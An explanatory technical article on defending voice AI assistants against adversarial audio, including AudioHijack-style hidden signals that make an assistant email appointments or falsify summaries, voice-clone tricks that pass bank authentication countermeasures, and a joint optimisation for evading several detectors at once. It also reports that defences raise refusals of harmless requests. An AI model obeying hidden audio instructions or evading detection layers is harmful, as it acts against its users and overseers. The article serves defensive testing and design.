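The application can use the two rules to trigger different responses. If either detector raises an alarm, it could withdraw the assistant's tools while the assistant handles that recording, and it could block the answer only if both do. A user who asked for a summary of a meeting would not notice the missing tools, so even frequent false alarms would cause little disruption. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary, they would notice, and the application could then ask for confirmation.

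Combining defences can also make a system refuse more harmless requests. In tests by Feng and colleagues, VoiceSHIELD alone raised the refusal rate for these requests from 17% to 31%, and a defensive prompt alone raised it to 46%. If each defence only adds refusals to the original 17%, a system using both would refuse between 46% and 60% of them.

### Attacks designed for a whole pipeline

Two studies of systems that recognise people by voice give a better idea of how layers perform against an attacker who expects them. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, note that these systems process sound in several steps, from waveform to features to model. An attack that fools only the model may leave traces at other steps, and a defender can check every step for inconsistencies.

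One check uses a property of the Fourier transform, which splits a waveform into its frequencies. For a waveform of $N$ ordinary numbers, the results satisfy

$$X_{N-k} = \overline{X_k}$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The second half of the results therefore mirrors the first. Some attacks bypass the waveform and change the frequency values directly, which breaks this symmetry. Travers and colleagues could detect all such attacks with one line of code. An attacker who knows about the check can restore the symmetry, but needs a larger perturbation and more computation.

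This check would not detect the perturbations in AudioHijack's recordings, because the attack changes the waveform itself and the symmetry then holds automatically. A layer that is very reliable against perturbations inserted one way can therefore be useless against those inserted another way.

Travers and colleagues then built an attack to get past both the model and the checks on earlier steps. They call its results "surreptitious": a listener finds the sound plausible, and the checks find nothing abnormal. In outline, the white-box version minimises two losses together:

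$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{attack}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{pipeline}}(x+\delta)$$

The first term makes the model give the attacker's answer. The second keeps the attack from standing out in the features from the intermediate steps. The perturbations were larger than those of earlier attacks, but listeners rated the recordings as at least as plausible.

The attack was less able to avoid detection in the black-box setting. The second loss requires the intermediate features, which a black-box attacker cannot observe. The attacker can build a substitute system, but its features must closely match the target's at every relevant step. Keeping intermediate results and detector scores private therefore makes a joint attack harder but does not remove the weakness.

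In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, showed that a black-box attacker can sometimes avoid this problem. They attacked systems like those that banks use to identify customers by voice. The caller has to repeat a random phrase, and three components must accept the recording:

- A speaker verifier compares the voice with a stored sample.
- A countermeasure checks whether the speech comes from a person or a machine.
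- A speech recogniser checks the words.

The attacker starts with a clone of the victim's voice, which already fools many speaker verifiers, and then removes signs of synthetic speech. For example, the attack replaces the silence at the beginning and end with silence from a real recording, adds a faint echo and boosts the middle frequencies. The seven changes take about four seconds in total and work for any victim and phrase, without access to the target system. Against a countermeasure called MCG, they raised the success rate from 1.9% to 65.8%. Because many countermeasures rely on these signs, the attacker does not need to copy any particular system's intermediate features.

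Kassis and Hengartner tested 14 countermeasures with five speaker verifiers, using 474 cloned recordings. They counted how many recordings got past each pair, which makes it possible to check whether the layers' misses were independent. They published only estimated success rates after three and six attempts, but the rate for one attempt follows from their formula. If $P$ is the share of recordings that pass both the verifier and the countermeasure, the success rate after $n$ attempts is

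$$1 - (1 - 0.86\,P)^n$$

The factor 0.86 is the average share of recordings that passed two commercial speech recognisers. The table uses this formula's $P$ for pairs that include Amazon's Voice ID, a commercial speaker verifier that accepted 65.3% of the modified clones.

| Countermeasure | Passes countermeasure | Would pass both if independent | Passes both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSNet | 62% | 40% | 47% | 1.2 |
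| MCG | 66% | 43% | 40% | 0.9 |
| WAV2VEC | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.5 |
| LCNN | 18% | 12% | 2% | 0.2 |

The last column divides the share of recordings that passed both systems by the share expected if passing one were independent of passing the other. SSNet and Voice ID tended to accept the same recordings, while LCNN mostly accepted ones that Voice ID rejected. The 2% for LCNN is about nine recordings, so the ratio is rough, but about 55 would have been expected under independence.

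A developer who picked each layer for its individual score would have missed the best pair, LCNN and Voice ID. LCNN had the worst error rate of the 14 countermeasures in ordinary tests, and WAV2VEC was better at stopping this attack on its own. But the attack's estimated success rate against LCNN and Voice ID together was 9.6% after six attempts, the lowest for any combination. When LCNN was paired with one of the other speaker verifiers, 15% of attacks passed both, close to the 17% expected if the two layers were independent.

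The changes that helped a clone get past LCNN may have reduced its resemblance to the victim in a way that Voice ID detected, though Kassis and Hengartner did not test this explanation. In a small listening study, participants also judged more of the modified clones (50%) than the plain ones (30%) to be a different speaker from the victim. AudioHijack's attacker faces a similar trade-off, because drawing attention to the altered audio makes the attack stronger but easier to detect. Layers with conflicting requirements can catch many more attacks together than their separate miss rates suggest.

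The study also shows that testing with ordinary attacks can be misleading. For MCG with one speaker verifier, the estimated success rate was 0% for plain clones, even after six attempts, and 99% for the modified clones.

Both figures depend on assumptions. Kassis and Hengartner tested the speech recognisers on only 25 recordings and assumed that passing them was independent of passing the other components. They also assumed that attempts are independent of one another. If some victims' cloned voices always fail, six attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts.

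### What Chen's remark about single-point defences means

Meng Chen, the lead author of the AudioHijack study, told IEEE Spectrum that "single-point defenses struggle to resist our attack". Futurism quotes this directly after his comment that the signal works whatever the user says, which makes it sound like a judgement on defences in general. *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), AI Nexus Daily's repost of the Spectrum article, places the remark after the results for the warning prompt and the self-check, then describes attention monitoring as the only effective countermeasure.

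Chen and colleagues tested the countermeasures one at a time and found that most of them are weak alone. They recommend "complementary detection signals" against adaptive attackers, but did not test how well any combination works.

Chen attributes the weak results to the models' difficulty in distinguishing the user's intent from the attack. If so, a warning prompt, a self-check and several rewordings of the self-check would probably fail on the same attacks, because they all rely on the same model's judgement. Adding a judge that never receives the audio would be more useful.

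Shared components can cause the same problem. Some signals made for Voxtral-Mini also worked on Voxtral Small, although the two models share only an audio encoder. A guard model or speech recogniser from another company may therefore be vulnerable to the same signal as the assistant if it uses the same encoder. According to AI Nexus Daily, Chen said that closed models often use open-source components such as pretrained encoders, and that his team is investigating attacks on them. When choosing layers, developers should therefore consider each layer's components as well as its name and supplier.

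### The meeting recording, stage by stage

Suppose the user uploads the altered meeting recording and types the request for a summary. When the file arrives, the application can distinguish the typed request from the recording, which came from elsewhere, and it needs to preserve that distinction at every later stage. Based on the request alone, the application can withhold the calendar and email tools, since a summary needs neither. This stops the attack from sending the email even if every detector misses it.

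The next layer processes the sound and should damage the artificial echo without making the speech harder to understand. Mel inversion or a diffusion model might do this, but both still need to be tested against AudioHijack. Until then, developers should treat this layer as a possible extra obstacle and assume that the adversarial signal gets through.

A separate speech recogniser then transcribes what people said. The transcript contains nothing suspicious, so it doesn't reveal the attack, but a later check can compare the transcript with the assistant's answer. For this comparison, the recogniser should not share an audio encoder with the assistant. A guard against forbidden content would only add false alarms here, though a developer may still need one against jailbreaks.

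The audio-language model now begins generating the answer the attacker wants. The attention detector is the only layer with good measured results against this attack, and it has to finish before the application releases a tool call or displays the answer. An hour-long meeting could make detection harder, because the detector averages attention over the audio and the altered music may be only a small part of it. The developer would need to test this on long recordings and might have to average attention over shorter sections instead.

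Next, a judge that does not process the audio compares the assistant's answer with the user's request and the independent transcript. This could expose both the unrequested email and a false claim that the recording is silent. The judge must treat the transcript as evidence and ignore any instructions in it, because an attacker can also insert instructions by saying them aloud during the meeting.

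Finally, the application blocks the calendar and email calls. If the user had asked it to email the summary to a colleague, the application would instead have to rely on a confirmation and on the rule about where the recipient comes from.

The table lists these components and what each could do against four variants of the attack. In the last variant, the recogniser is compromised, so the attacker doesn't need to alter a recording.

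| Component | Emails appointments after a request for a summary | Changes the recipient of a requested email | Falsifies or refuses the summary | Compromised recogniser adds a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools chosen from the user's request | Prevents it | No | No | No |
| Recipient must come from the user | Prevents it | Prevents it | No | No |
| Processing that damages the echo | Untested | Untested | Untested | No |
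| Attention detector | Often catches it | Often catches it | Often catches it | No |
| Judge with an independent transcript | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it | May catch it |
| Confirmation shown by the application | If the user checks | If the user checks | No | If the user checks |

The first two components make certain actions impossible as long as the application code works and the user's request is genuine, so they don't have a miss rate as detectors do. Adding a weak detector to a strict permission rule therefore does little for the actions the rule already covers. A weak detector matters more for the false or missing summary, where the only defences are the attention detector and two components that researchers have not tested on AudioHijack. Overlapping misses also matter most for this variant.

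Only a second transcript or a confirmation can help against the compromised recogniser. The application's log for all four variants should also include both transcripts and each detector's score.

### Testing the whole combination

A test should measure what the complete system does. For the meeting recording, the attack succeeds if the system sends an email or gives the user a false summary. Counting only how often the model writes the attacker's words would ignore the permission rules, and counting only emails would miss the false summaries.

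For each attack, the tester should also run every layer and record which ones raise an alarm, even when an earlier layer would have stopped the attack in normal use. Otherwise, later layers are tested only on attacks that earlier ones missed, and the tester cannot tell how much the layers overlap. With complete records, the tester can calculate the same ratio as for the speaker verifiers and countermeasures, and remove layers that add false alarms but hardly any protection.

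The most important part is an adaptive attack on all the layers at once. Extending the losses in the AudioHijack and surreptitious attacks gives

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \hat{C},\; g \sim G}\Big[\,L(M(g(x'), c),\, r) + \sum_j \lambda_j \max\big(s_j(g(x'), c) - t_j,\; 0\big)\Big]$$

Here $G$ contains the distortions that the defence or the recording conditions apply, and detector $j$ raises an alarm when its score $s_j$ exceeds the threshold $t_j$. The sum is zero when no detector raises an alarm. The tester should try different weights $\lambda_j$, because a search that puts too much weight on avoiding one detector may fail to find audio that controls the assistant.

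For some layers, such as a judge that reads a transcript, an attacker can't calculate how to change the waveform. The tester can search for attacks using a similar model that does allow this calculation, then try the resulting signals on the real system. Testers should have white-box access even if customers will not, since parameters can leak and companies may publish related models. A separate black-box test with a limited number of queries shows how much protection secrecy adds.

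A low attack success rate may mean only that the search for an attack was poor. The tester can check this by removing one layer at a time and confirming that the attack gets past the rest more often. Allowing a larger perturbation and more search steps should also raise the success rate. If the rate stays near zero even with a clearly audible perturbation, the search may be faulty. Results should include the number of steps, so that readers can see whether success was still rising when the search stopped.

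The test also needs many different signals. Chen and colleagues computed only one signal for each model and target response, in one randomly chosen carrier. This measures well how one signal handles different requests, but not how much results vary between recordings. If none of $n$ independently made signals succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for 200 signals. AudioHijack takes 32 minutes on two graphics processors to compute a signal for a one-minute clip, so 200 signals would take about 107 hours. A search against several layers would take longer.

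Testers should try each adversarial signal on different kinds of requests from those used to make it. For example, they could train signals on requests for summaries and translations, then test them on questions about a speaker's identity, requests for action items and follow-up questions in another language. They should also swap the two sets, because a defence may have been tuned to one kind of request.

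Tests on harmless audio should include the recordings most likely to cause false alarms, such as meetings in echoing rooms, music behind speech and requests for a word-for-word transcript. The tester should count refusals, missing tools, unnecessary confirmations and mistakes in summaries, because all of these make the assistant less useful. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no more than one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 harmless recordings without a single alarm. A few hundred clips are only enough to reveal a detector that is clearly unusable.

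Delay depends on how the layers are arranged. A guard that takes 0.1 seconds and a transcript check that takes 0.3 seconds add 0.4 seconds if they run one after the other, but 0.3 seconds if they run in parallel. The tester should measure the time until the assistant starts to answer and until it can use a tool, and report the slowest cases as well as the average.

The last tests should use the product's real audio path. According to AI Nexus Daily, Eugene Bagdasarian, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told IEEE Spectrum that compression and other processing could weaken the attack in practice. The audio path may also weaken the defences. When Kassis and Hengartner sent their modified clones over a telephone connection, the clones' success rate rose against five of the eight countermeasures they tested this way, though it fell from 11.6% to 6.0% against WAV2VEC.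 They had adjusted the thresholds of some countermeasures for telephone sound, so the connection alone may not explain the changes.

When testing playback through the air, the tester should vary the room, distance, loudspeaker and microphone, and have someone speak a request at the same time. The attacker's search should include simulated rooms, because a signal made for direct file input may fail in a room for reasons unrelated to the defence. The tester should also play harmless recordings under the same conditions, with the detectors' thresholds fixed beforehand. A new model version, encoder or threshold requires a new search for attacks, since signals made for the old system may fail on the new one even if it is no safer.
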